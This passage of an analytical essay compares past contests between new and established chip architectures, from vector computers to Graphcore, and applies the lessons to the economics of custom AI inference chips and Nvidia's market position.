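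Users had to rewrite their software to get this gain. A vector program arranges its work in long lists, which is rarely the best way to divide it among hundreds of processors that each have their own memory. Compilers couldn't make this change automatically, so programmers had to split up the data and write the code to send messages between processors themselves. In 2005 most users still considered the tools for this inadequate.

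Governments paid for much of the early development of parallel computers. The US defence research agency DARPA funded dozens of parallel designs from the mid-1980s, and public programmes helped research sites buy the machines. Industrial customers kept their vector computers until the mid-1990s, when Sun, SGI and IBM began selling parallel machines that were based on their ordinary workstations and could already run important applications. The number of industrial machines among the world's 500 fastest rose from 85 in June 1995 to 241 in June 1999.

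Cray's vector machines kept improving, from 8 processors in 1988 to 32 in 1995. But Cray stayed too long with a fast, expensive type of circuit that microprocessor makers didn't use. The National Academies' *Brief History of Supercomputing* explains that mass-produced processors were falling in price much faster than custom ones. In June 1993, five of the ten fastest computers were traditional vector machines. By November 1998, microprocessors powered all ten. Clusters of standard computers then took over, growing from 7 of the top 500 in November 1999 to 294 five years later.

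These counts exaggerate the change somewhat. The ranking uses a single test, which the National Academies think overstates the performance of machines with standard processors relative to custom ones by at least a factor of two. Vector computers also remained better for some scientific work. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine that cost about $500 million, became the world's fastest computer in 2002.

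Most of the companies that pioneered parallel computing did not survive to profit from it. Thinking Machines held the top four places in the first TOP500 ranking, in June 1993, and stopped making hardware the next year. Strohmaier and colleagues found that, of the 14 major supercomputer companies of the early 1990s, only IBM and three Japanese makers of vector machines survived the decade on their own. Similarly, a buyer could correctly predict that specialised chips will succeed but choose a supplier that fails.

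Higher speed wasn't enough to keep ETA Systems, a vector computer company, in business. In 1987 it sold a machine with a much higher peak speed than Cray's competing model, but it had neglected standard operating systems and programming tools. Its owner closed it in 1989.

### GPUs against CPUs for neural networks

In the late 2000s, researchers trained neural networks on CPUs, and GPUs were the challengers. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) compared an Nvidia gaming card with a dual-core CPU and found the card 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest gains on large networks. For a network with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. At those rates, 30 million examples would take about 15 hours on the GPU and more than a month on the CPU, so the GPU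 made it practical to run experiments that researchers would otherwise not have tried.

Other tests gave similar results. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports a training speed-up of more than 40 times, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports one of more than 50 times.

Intel disputed such figures. Its engineers tuned 14 programs for both kinds of chip and found that an Nvidia card was only 2.5 times as fast as a quad-core CPU on average, according to Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing*. The card was more than 14 times as fast on some of the programs. Intel had an interest in a low figure, but it had a point about tuning. The card that Raina and colleagues used had less than 20 times the peak arithmetic speed of their two CPU cores, so a gain of 72 times suggests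 that the CPU program was running well below its own limit. Even after a generous correction for this, GPUs were much faster at big matrix multiplications.

In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition competition with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) described training a network with a billion weights in a couple of days on 3 machines with 12 GPUs in total. Google had used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for networks of that size.

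Faster arithmetic can't account for all of that difference. Together, the 12 GPUs could do about 12 trillion operations a second. 16,000 CPU cores could match that at less than a billion each, which was slow even for CPUs of the time. Much of the gain must have come from better code and from the fast network that Coates and colleagues installed between their machines.

Researchers had little existing software to hold them back, but they had to write new programs for GPUs. The first kernel that Coates and colleagues wrote reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the neural network so that groups of neurons shared the same inputs, which let the GPU use ordinary matrix multiplication. On one type of card, the main kernels then reached 700 to 900 billion operations a second. This is an early example of shaping a model to fit Nvidia's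 chips, as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

The first buyers were university researchers, who could get a suitable graphics card for a few hundred dollars. CPUs were also improving more slowly. By 2009 power limits had stopped their clock speeds from rising, so CPU makers were adding cores, but existing learning algorithms were hard to adapt to multiple cores.

### Dedicated chips in Bitcoin mining

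Bitcoin miners compete to find a number for which a fixed calculation, called a hash function, gives a sufficiently small result. They can only do this by trying enormous numbers of candidates. Each trial is short, needs almost no memory and doesn't depend on the others.

Bitcoin miners began with CPUs, moved to GPUs and then tried reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). Dedicated chips replaced all three from 2013 onward. Gizmodo's *Digital Drills* compares a $2,000 FPGA machine from January 2013 with the Avalon, a dedicated miner released the next month. The Avalon cost less and had 60 times the computing power.

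The slides for *Bitcoin Mining*, a University of New Mexico lecture, list 20 to 200 million trials a second for a good graphics card and 2 trillion for a $6,000 dedicated miner from January 2014. If the best cards cost $300 each, $6,000 would have bought 20 of them, together running 4 billion trials a second. The dedicated miner would then have been about 500 times as fast for the same money.

Bitcoin miners were the first customers for dedicated mining chips. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how they organised and financed the new chip industry from scratch. They had hardly any software to move, since a mining program repeats one short calculation. GPUs kept getting faster, but too slowly to matter against a 500-fold gap. According to CoinDesk (2020), no new technology had yet overtaken dedicated chips the way each earlier type of hardware had overtaken the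 one before.

Bitcoin's rules also forced miners to switch from GPUs to specialised chips. The network pays out about the same number of coins each day, however much computing power the miners have. If total computing power rises 100-fold, a miner who keeps the same GPU receives a hundredth as many coins and soon earns less than the electricity costs.

The designers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum wanted to discourage dedicated chips, so they chose a hash function whose speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Some companies sold dedicated Ethereum mining machines from 2018, but GPUs remained in wide use until the network ended mining in 2022. A specialised chip has a much smaller advantage over a GPU when the same kind of memory limits the speed of both.

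### Arm chips in Macs and cloud servers

For decades, most personal computers and servers have used x86 processors from Intel or AMD. Programs compiled for x86 don't run on Arm processors, which phones use, because the two have different instruction sets.

Apple began replacing Intel's chips in its Macs with its own Arm chips in November 2020. It claimed that the new MacBook Air's processor was up to 3.5 times as fast as the previous Intel model's. Software called Rosetta 2 translated programs built for Intel chips, mostly before they first ran, and Apple had built features into its chip to help. In early benchmarks, translated programs ran at nearly 80% of the speed of native ones, so they ran faster than before on a chip more than 1.25 times as fast as the old one. Apple plans to phase out Rosetta in 2027.

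The first customers for Apple's own Mac processors were ordinary Mac buyers, many of whom didn't need to know which processor was inside. Apple soon stopped selling Intel models, so software companies had to support the new processors. Intel's years-long delay in introducing a new manufacturing process also helped Apple. Mac sales rose from $28.6 billion in Apple's 2020 financial year to $40.2 billion in 2022, but the pandemic also increased demand for computers, and sales fell back to $29.4 billion in 2023.

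In cloud data centres the gain was much smaller. Amazon claimed that its Graviton2 Arm servers, launched in 2020, offered up to 40% better performance per dollar than comparable x86 servers. In late 2024 it reported that Graviton chips made up more than half of the CPU capacity it had added over the previous two years.

Google has published the most detailed account of moving software to a new architecture. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 38,156 changes that Google's engineers made so that the company's programs could run on Arm as well as x86. Google had the source code, so it could recompile the programs instead of translating the compiled versions.

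The engineers on the first large services to move had expected a "herculean task". At first almost nothing in a package might compile, but simple fixes to a few shared libraries often solved the problem for many programs at once. Most of the work turned out to be small changes to settings:

| Type of change | Share of all changes |
|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 84% |
| The programs' own code | 1% |
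| Everything else, such as tests, monitoring and tools | 15% |

Some of the remaining faults were harder to find. Tests failed because they required two floating-point results to match exactly, and some programs relied on x86's stricter rules about the order in which changes to memory become visible to processors.

Google moved its largest services to Arm servers by hand. Its 50 biggest users account for only about 60% of its computing, which wasn't enough to keep the new servers busy, so Google automated the remaining moves. One tool made the same small change in thousands of places, and another moved each program gradually and moved it back if it crashed more often. By 2025 Google had ported about 30,000 of more than 100,000 packages. An AI agent built on a 2025 model could fix 30% of a sample of 245 past build and test failures.

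Arm has taken a large share of new capacity at both cloud companies, but they still buy x86 servers, which have improved quickly, particularly AMD's.

Amazon and Google seem to have succeeded with Arm server chips because they owned clouds. Independent companies had little success selling Arm servers in the 2010s. Calxeda closed in 2013, and Qualcomm gave up its server chips in 2018. Their customers would have had to port their software for a modest gain and rely on a small supplier. Amazon and Google could port their own services first and keep the profit an outside chip maker would have made.

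### Lisp machines and Itanium

Lisp was the main programming language for AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. It lets a variable hold any type of data, so an ordinary processor has to run extra instructions to check types. Lisp machines checked types in hardware while doing the arithmetic. AI laboratories bought them first, often with government money. The machines cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and their makers had sold perhaps 7,000 by 1988.

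Lisp machine makers sold too few machines to pay for new chips that kept up with general-purpose microprocessors, which improved by about 52% a year from 1986. At that rate, a specialised chip with a tenfold lead would lose it in five and a half years unless it improved too. Better compilers also removed many of the extra instructions that general-purpose processors needed to run Lisp. Customers could soon run Lisp well enough on a cheaper workstation that also ran their other software, and Symbolics, the leading Lisp machine maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

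Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed Itanium to replace existing server processors. Itanium relied on the compiler to choose which instructions to run at the same time, which was supposed to free space on the chip for more arithmetic. But a compiler can't determine in advance whether a number will be in a fast cache or slow main memory, so Itanium often had to wait for data.

In 1997 the research firm IDC forecast that annual sales of Intel's Itanium would reach $38 billion by 2001. The first Itanium was released in 2001, but customers bought only a few thousand systems with it. It ran x86 programs much more slowly than ordinary x86 chips did. In 2003 AMD extended x86 to 64 bits, which gave customers Itanium's most useful feature and let them run their old programs at full speed. Intel adopted the same extension in 2004. Hewlett-Packard's existing server customers kept Itanium in production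 until Intel shipped the last chips in 2021.

### Cell and Xeon Phi

Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, released in 2006. It combined one ordinary core with up to eight simpler ones that did most of the arithmetic. Its peak of about 200 billion operations a second was several times that of a desktop CPU. Each simpler core could directly access only 256 kilobytes of memory, so programmers had to cut their data into small pieces and schedule every transfer.

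Sony sold more than 87 million PlayStation 3s, which gave game developers good reason to learn to program the console's Cell processor. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer with nearly 13,000 Cell chips, became the first to sustain a quadrillion operations a second. By then Nvidia's gaming cards had more than four times the Cell's peak speed and were easier to program. IBM stopped developing the Cell, and Sony chose an x86 processor from AMD for its next console, released in 2013.

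Intel's Xeon Phi put about 60 small x86 cores on one chip, so programmers could compile existing code for it with few changes. But the code ran well only if it used all the cores and their wide vector instructions. Each core could process eight numbers at once, so a program that used one core and processed one number at a time could reach only about 1/480 of the chip's peak performance. Rewriting a program to run fast on the Xeon Phi took much the same work as moving it to a GPU.

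Xeon Phi also had little or no speed advantage over GPUs to justify that work. The first version, from 2012, could do about 1 trillion high-precision operations a second, compared with 1.3 trillion for Nvidia's best GPU then. In 2016 the figures were about 3 trillion and 5 trillion. China's Tianhe-2, which used 48,000 Xeon Phis, was the world's fastest computer from 2013 to 2016, but Intel cancelled the next generation of Xeon Phi in 2017 and later ended the line.

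### Nervana and Graphcore

In 2016 Intel paid a reported $400 million for Nervana, a startup designing chips for neural networks. Nvidia's best GPU then had a peak of 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The next one, in 2017, added tensor cores and reached 125 trillion. Intel didn't launch commercial Nervana chips until late 2019. A month later it bought a competing company, Habana Labs, and soon stopped developing Nervana's designs. By May 2020 Nvidia had reached 312 trillion, so even a chip ten times as fast as the 2016 GPU would have been a third slower than Nvidia's best.

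Graphcore, a British startup, raised about $700 million for a chip that kept a neural network in SRAM. In public tests in 2021, its 16-chip system trained standard models somewhat more slowly than an eight-GPU Nvidia system, though Graphcore argued its system was better value. In 2022 the company lost about $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Models had also become too large to fit in the chip's SRAM. The second version had 900 megabytes, enough for the weights of the largest original BERT model at two bytes each. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, would have needed about 390 chips to store its weights at the same size.

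### Comparing the cases

| Challenger and incumbent | Gain | Existing programs | First buyers | Incumbent's progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors, vector computers | About 10 times per dollar | Rewritten | Government and research laboratories | Steady but expensive | Won |
| GPUs, CPUs | 10 to 70 times | Few, rewritten | University researchers | Slowing | Won for neural networks |
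| Bitcoin chips, GPUs | About 500 times per dollar | Almost none | Miners | Too slow to matter | Won |
| Apple's Arm chips, Intel | Up to 3.5 times | Translated, then recompiled | Mac buyers | Slow | Won in Macs |
| Arm servers, x86 | Up to 1.4 times per dollar | Recompiled | Cloud companies | Fast | Shares the market |
| Lisp machines, workstations | Large at first, for Lisp | Lisp only | AI laboratories | About 1.5 times a year | Failed |
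| Itanium, x86 | Little | Ran slowly | Hewlett-Packard's customers | Fast | Failed |
| Cell, CPUs and GPUs | Several times the peak of a CPU | Rewritten | Sony | Fast | Failed outside one console |
| Xeon Phi, GPUs | None at peak | Ran, but slowly until rewritten | Government laboratories | Fast | Failed |
| Nervana, GPUs | Gone by launch | Ported | Few | Sixfold in one year | Failed |
| Graphcore, GPUs | Little on standard models | Ported | Researchers and cloud companies | Fast | Failed |

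The usual explanation for success is a gain large enough to pay for rewriting software. That fits the GPUs and the clusters of microprocessors, whose users had to rewrite almost everything. Arm servers are the exception, with a gain of only 1.4 times. They make more sense in terms of money saved. For a fixed amount of work, a chip with *g* times the performance per dollar saves this share of the hardware bill:

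share saved = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*

A 1.4-fold gain cuts the bill by 29%, a 10-fold gain by 90% and a 100-fold gain by 99%. A company with a very large bill will therefore accept a small gain if it can move its software cheaply. Larger gains matter most when they make new work possible, as they did for Raina and colleagues.

The gain also has to appear in the customer's own programs. Cell had a high peak speed, but many programmers couldn't get near it.

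A fixed workload makes it easier to design a specialised chip, and Bitcoin mining is an extreme example. But GPUs took over neural networks while researchers were constantly changing their models, partly because GPUs were flexible. Ethereum's hash function hardly changed, yet GPUs kept much of its mining market. Specialising for a fixed task brings a large gain only if a general-purpose chip wastes most of its energy or silicon on that task.

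Translating old programs to run on a new chip has a mixed record. It worked for Apple because the new chip was fast enough to make up for the speed lost in translation, and failed for Itanium because that chip was not. Google recompiled its code, so it didn't need translation. The ability to run old code is of little use if the code has to change to run fast, as with Xeon Phi.

Having one company own both the hardware and the software seems to matter most when the gain is modest. It allowed Apple to move all its customers at once, and it distinguishes Amazon and Google from the companies that failed with Arm servers before them. It doesn't guarantee success, since Sony controlled the PlayStation and still abandoned Cell after one generation. It also isn't necessary when the gain is large, since nobody owned both in neural network research or Bitcoin mining.

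The speed of the incumbent separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table, though not perfectly. If a challenger is *g* times as good as today's incumbent, arrives after *t* years and faces an incumbent that improves by a factor of *r* each year, its lead on arrival is:

lead on arrival = *g* ÷ *r*ᵗ

Suppose a new chip is designed to have three times the performance of current GPUs and takes 18 months to reach customers. If GPUs double in performance each year, the chip will arrive with 3 ÷ 2.83, or about 1.06, times the performance of the GPUs then on sale. If GPUs improve by 20% a year, it will have about 2.3 times their performance. Every failure in the table faced an incumbent or a third competitor that was improving quickly. Among the successes, again only Arm in the cloud did, and there the cloud companies could keep designing new versions of their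 own chips and accept a small lead.

Most such lists omit production volume, but it may matter just as much. Microprocessors and gaming GPUs were mass-market products when they entered scientific computing, and Apple had already paid for much of its chip development by selling phones. Each could spread the cost of new designs over millions of buyers, which Lisp machines, Itanium and Graphcore couldn't do. On this view, a specialised chip usually loses to a mass-produced general one, as vector computers did. Bitcoin chips are the only product in the table that clearly beat a more general processor by specialising. Cell is the opposite exception, because it failed despite its high production volume.

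### How much can such cases prove?

Eleven cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially when several of them often apply together. Apple had a faster chip, good translation of existing programs, control of its software and a slow competitor, so its success doesn't show which of these it needed.

The famous cases are also unrepresentative. Strohmaier and colleagues list more than 40 supercomputer makers that had gone out of business by 1999 and only ten that were still active. Most of the failed companies are largely forgotten. A list with equal numbers of successes and failures therefore makes success look far more common than it was.

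Whether a new architecture looks successful can also depend on when it is judged. Roadrunner, which used Cell processors, was the world's fastest computer in 2008, and Tianhe-2, which used Xeon Phi, was the fastest in 2013. An observer in either year could have counted the newer architecture as a success. First results for a new inference chip are equally weak evidence of how it will stand five years later.

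Analogies with past displacements can mislead. *Are mobile processors ready for HPC?*, a 2013 paper by the Barcelona researchers, suggested that "history may be about to repeat itself", with cheap phone chips displacing server processors as cheap microprocessors had displaced vector computers. But phone chips fell well short of their theoretical speed in real programs, and they didn't take over. An Arm machine, Japan's Fugaku, did become the fastest supercomputer in 2020, but its expensive custom processor, with wide vector units and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had more in common with the vector computers displaced in the 1990s than with a phone chip.

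### Where inference fits

The gains from today's specialised inference chips look more like those from Arm servers than those from Bitcoin chips. At high throughput, Jalapeño beat Blackwell per watt and Ironwood beat it per dollar, but both by less than a factor of two. A 1.5-fold gain per dollar, like Ironwood's, cuts the hardware bill by a third. Only customers who want very fast answers see gains of ten times or more. For them, specialised chips can make new products possible, as GPUs made new work possible for researchers in 2009.

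Decode also resembles Ethereum mining more than Bitcoin mining, because memory bandwidth usually limits it. Chips that rely on SRAM avoid that limit, but models can outgrow their memory, as happened with Graphcore's chips.

Matrix multiplication has dominated neural networks since before AlexNet, but other parts of the models keep changing. A compiler can usually predict memory use better for a neural network than for the programs that Itanium handled poorly, which helps designs like Groq's. Mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention make memory use somewhat less predictable.

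Google's experience with Arm suggests that moving most software is easier than engineers fear, and PyTorch and shared serving engines now make inference code easier to move, as common compilers did for Google's software. Only 74 of Google's 38,156 changes involved assembly or code written for x86's vector instructions, but Christopher and colleagues list fast vector code among the work that remains hard to automate. The equivalent code in inference is the kernels, which determine most of the speed, so these exceptions matter more here. Coding agents have improved a great deal since that study, as the work on Jalapeño shows, so its estimate of what AI can do is out of date.

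Several of the largest users of inference also design their own chips, as Amazon and Google did with Arm. They can port a few very large services, keep the chips busy with their own work and avoid paying Nvidia's margin. A startup selling to many small customers is more like Calxeda.

GPUs' advantage in sales volume is less clear than it once was. Nvidia's data centre GPUs are now separate products from its gaming cards, and a single AI company can order enough inference chips to spread the cost of designing them. However, Nvidia still sells far more than any rival.

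Inference differs most from the successful cases in that the incumbent is still improving quickly. Intel was years behind schedule when Apple dropped its chips, and CPU clock speeds had stalled when researchers moved to GPUs. Nvidia more than doubled the memory bandwidth of its GPUs between the B300 and Rubin, about a year apart. A rival that takes two years to design a chip and get it into data centres therefore has to aim well beyond the GPUs on sale when it starts.

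## Who gains by switching, and who has switched?

Designing a chip that will beat future GPUs requires a large upfront investment. In February 2025, Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year* quoted industry estimates of $500 million for one version of an ambitious chip, and up to twice that with the software and surrounding parts. In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* also gave a figure of about $500 million.

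### When a design pays for itself

Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and cuts the cost of serving a model by 30%. The company may also need a team to maintain separate software for it. The time needed to recover the design cost is then:

years = design cost ÷ (30% × yearly inference bill − yearly software cost)

Only the design cost in this table comes from a source. The other figures are illustrative.

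| Yearly inference bill | Yearly saving | Time to recover design cost | With $100 million a year for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | 17 years | Never |
| $500 million | $150 million | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| $2 billion | $600 million | 10 months | 1 year |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 2 months | 2 months |

If it also has to pay for the software team, a company that spends less than about $333 million a year on inference never recovers the design cost. If the design costs $1 billion, any company that does recover the cost takes twice as long.

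The design may also fail. Reuters notes that a first tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars, takes about six months to produce a finished chip and may not work, in which case the company has to find the fault and repeat the step. If the company with the $2 billion bill used a working chip for three years, it would save $1.5 billion after software costs, so the project is worth trying only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of success. With a $10 billion bill, a chance of about 6% would be enough, so the largest companies can afford several failures.

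Volume also matters, because the cost of designing a chip is spread over every unit made. OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips running by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip estimated for Jalapeño systems, that would be about 8 million chips. Five designs at $500 million each would add about $310 to the cost of each chip. A startup that spent $500 million on one design and sold 10,000 chips would have to add $50,000 to each.

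### How long the saving lasts

The table assumes that the 30% saving lasts, but GPUs keep improving, so the earlier formula for a challenger's lead applies here too. If GPU performance per dollar doubles every year, a chip that arrives in two years with three times the performance per dollar of today's GPU will have only 0.75 times that of the GPUs then on sale.

A faster project can avoid this. With OpenAI's nine months of design plus six months of manufacturing, the same chip would arrive after 15 months with a lead of 1.26 times. If the first tape-out failed and the second took another six months, the chip would be about 11% behind.

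A new chip's cost advantage also shrinks after it arrives, because GPUs keep improving while the company is still ordering it. Suppose a company adds $2 billion of inference capacity a year, measured by lifetime cost, and its new chip is 30% cheaper per token than the newest GPU. If GPUs double in performance per dollar each year, they become cheaper than the chip after about six months. The chips ordered before then save about $160 million in total, far less than the design cost. If GPUs improve by 20% a year, the company can keep ordering its own chip for almost two years and save about $620 million.

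A company can keep its lead by designing new chips regularly, and OpenAI and Broadcom plan several generations. But if a company has to spend $500 million on a new design and $100 million on software every year, those costs equal the 30% it would save on a $2 billion annual bill. A company with a $10 billion annual bill would still save $2.4 billion a year after those costs.

Two published models reach similar conclusions about scale. In 2016, engineers who had studied Bitcoin mining centres proposed the "two-for-two" rule for dedicated chips in data centres. Under this rule, a new chip is likely to save money if the existing system costs at least twice as much per year as the chip costs to design, and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation. For a $500 million design, the existing system would have to cost at least $1 billion a year, and halving that bill would recover the design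 cost in one year. With a $2 billion bill, a 25% saving would recover it in the same time.

The engineers later advised aiming for an eightfold improvement, the product of three factors of two: one for the saving itself, one in case the chip performs worse than expected or better software speeds up the old hardware, and one for newer GPUs released in the meantime. At high throughput, Jalapeño and Ironwood beat Blackwell by less than a factor of two, so their advantage would not fully cover even one of these factors.

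Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compared buying one specialised processor with spending the same money on a series of improving general ones. The specialised processor is the better choice if it does more work in total over the period. This requires an initial speed advantage of at least:

advantage needed = ((1 + *λ*)ᵀ − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + *λ*))

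Here *λ* is the yearly improvement of the general processor, and *T* is the number of years the specialised one has to be in use to justify its price. *T* is longer when fewer chips share the design cost. Thompson and Spanuth assumed a design cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip and a four-year life for general processors. They calculated how many specialised chips a project would need to produce:

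| Speed advantage | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The first rate is for 2000 to 2004 and the second is for 2008 to 2013. Because of the slowdown, a chip needed only a twofold advantage to be worthwhile at about the same volume where it had once needed a hundredfold advantage.

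The general processors in that study were mainly CPUs. For inference, the GPU now takes their place, and it is improving quickly. If *λ* is 100% and the other assumptions stay the same, a specialised chip needs an advantage of 2.2 times even if it sells in unlimited numbers. Unlimited sales bring the design cost per chip close to zero, which halves the chip's price and reduces *T* to two years. Over those two years, the GPUs on sale average 2.2 times today's performance. This requirement is somewhat too strict, because the model assumes that buyers upgrade their GPUs continuously, while real buyers keep them for years.

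Thompson and Spanuth also warned that as users leave general processors, falling sales leave less money to improve them, so more users leave. GPUs show no sign of this yet. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier.

In their model, rewriting software costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. They pointed out that a company that has moved to specialised chips would have to pay this cost again to return to GPUs, so it may keep the specialised chips even after GPUs catch up.

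### Efficiency or Nvidia's margin?

Thompson and Spanuth assumed that both kinds of chip sell at the same mark-up, an assumption that leaves out much of what a large buyer can save today. Nvidia's gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so about $25 of every $100 customers paid covered the cost of the products.

Suppose a company designs a chip that performs the same as a GPU and costs as much to make. If its manufacturing partner takes a gross margin of 50%, the company pays about half the GPU's price. If hardware makes up 70% of the total cost of serving, the company saves 35% of that total. The next table compares this with a chip that produces 1.43 times as many tokens but sells at Nvidia's margin. All the figures are illustrative.

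| | Hardware | Power and other costs | Tokens | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 70 | 30 | 1 | 100 |
| Equal efficiency, lower margin | 35 | 30 | 1 | 65 |
| Higher efficiency, Nvidia's margin | 70 | 30 | 1.43 | 70 |
| Higher efficiency, lower margin | 35 | 30 | 1.43 | 45 |

Nearly all of the advantage of Google's Ironwood TPU over the B200 comes from price, so it resembles the chip with equal efficiency and a lower margin. *Chip competition heats up for Nvidia* (Rao, 2026) also names total cost of ownership as an advantage of the TPU.

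Cutting prices to remove this saving would be expensive for Nvidia. If it halved all its prices and sold the same amount, its quarterly operating income would fall from $77.5 billion to about $20 billion. It would lose much less by offering discounts only to customers with a good alternative.

This gives large buyers another reason to design a chip. Sources told Reuters in 2025 that people inside OpenAI saw its first chip partly as a way to negotiate better terms with other suppliers. After the Jalapeño results, Sarah Friar of OpenAI wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that a credible choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline". A 5% discount on $10 billion of GPUs saves $500 million, enough to pay for a chip design even if the company hardly uses the chip.

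There is little sign so far that competition has forced Nvidia to lower its prices. Its gross margin was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but more expensive memory could explain the fall as easily as discounts could.

### Who has switched

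If these calculations are right, only very large companies should design their own chips. Companies' actual choices mostly match this, but none of the six large buyers below has stopped using Nvidia's GPUs.

| Company | Its own AI chip | Other alternatives to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015 | |
| Amazon | Trainium | Cerebras, in a planned combination with Trainium |
| Microsoft | Maia | |
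| Meta | MTIA | AMD GPUs |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with first use planned for late 2026 | Cerebras, AMD GPUs |
| Anthropic | Design team announced in August 2026 | TPUs, Trainium, AMD GPUs |

Google has gone furthest with its own chips, called TPUs, and also supplies them to others. But it still offers Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, in its cloud, as does Microsoft. Some of Google's cloud customers already have software that runs on CUDA, so Google has a reason to buy GPUs even if it prefers TPUs for its own models.

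Anthropic is the best example of a company that uses specialised chips at scale without having designed them. *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge* puts Anthropic's TPU use at about 1 gigawatt in 2026, with a commitment to 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Its source for the deal is a filing by Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs. According to The Next Web (2026), the filing makes the larger deployment conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial success, so it isn't a firm order for the full amount.

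Anthropic also influences the design of the chips it buys. Amazon says Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium and works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future versions. This gives Anthropic some of the benefits of designing its own chip without paying the full cost.

Axios reports that OpenAI relied almost exclusively on Nvidia for training and inference until it recently began using Cerebras chips for some inference. Nvidia remains a key partner, especially for training new models.

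OpenAI may also have replaced its first chip design. In February 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI would finish that design within a few months and could test a chip later that year, but working samples of Jalapeño appeared only in June 2026. Counting back six months for manufacturing and nine for design puts Jalapeño's start at about March 2025, after the Reuters report. Alternatively, the original project may have taken longer than the nine months suggest.

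Microsoft and Meta have had more trouble. Reuters wrote in 2025 that both had struggled to produce satisfactory chips "despite years of effort", but IBM's *The great AI chip rush* lists both among the companies still developing their own. Meta planned to spend $60 billion on AI infrastructure in the year after the Reuters report, and Microsoft $80 billion in 2025, so a $500 million design would be less than 1% of either company's spending for the year.

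Nvidia's sales provide another way to test whether it is mainly the largest buyers that are switching. In the October quarter, it sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. Slower growth in sales to hyperscalers is what one would expect if they were doing more of their work on their own chips. But smaller AI clouds also rent GPUs to the large AI laboratories, so some of the growth in the second group may come from large users getting their GPUs from a different supplier.

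The prediction that only giants can switch applies much more to designing chips than to using them, because medium-sized companies can rent chips from a rival supplier. In the earlier example, switching cost $2.4 million upfront and $3.8 million a year with AI doing most of the porting. A company with a $100 million annual inference bill that saved 30% by renting would recover the upfront cost in about a month.

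Few of the known moves are ordinary purchases, though. Amazon and AMD have invested in Anthropic or committed to do so, AMD has offered shares to OpenAI, and Etched's first customer, Jane Street, is also an investor. These deals show that the buyers expect the chips to work, but not that they would choose them at full price.

Chinese companies have a different reason to switch, because they may not be able to buy Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October assumes no sales of data centre computing products in China. Where Nvidia's GPUs aren't available, a local chip can sell well without matching them. Shares in the Chinese chip company Enflame rose 180% on their first day of trading in September, according to Rao.

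### Nvidia's share and the Groq deal

Nvidia's share of inference may be growing despite these alternatives. In *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, Chen (2026) wrote in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training further into inference. Its exact share is hard to calculate because owners can switch the same GPUs between training and inference from day to day.

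Revenue shares also exaggerate how much of the work Nvidia's chips do. Suppose Nvidia sells a GPU for $100, and Google pays $50 for a TPU that does the same amount of work. If equal numbers of each are bought, Nvidia gets two-thirds of the money for half the computing capacity. Counts of chips sold on the open market leave out Google's own TPUs.

Specialised chips can also become more widely used without reducing Nvidia's share, because Nvidia can sell them itself. In December 2025 it agreed to license Groq's technology and hired the startup's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff, in a deal reported at $20 billion. Three months earlier, investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion. The reported price would have paid for 40 chip designs at $500 million each, but it equalled about seven weeks of Nvidia's operating income at the time.

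The deal gave Nvidia technology and saved it development time, because Groq's chips already existed. Within a year, Nvidia's customers could buy very fast inference from their existing supplier. Groq continued as a separate company, but much of its senior team now worked for Nvidia.

AMD's agreement to buy Taalas follows the same pattern. A startup can therefore design a valuable chip without taking many customers from the established companies. After such a deal, customers may get the new chip's efficiency, but they still pay a large supplier's margin.

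### Buying whatever is available

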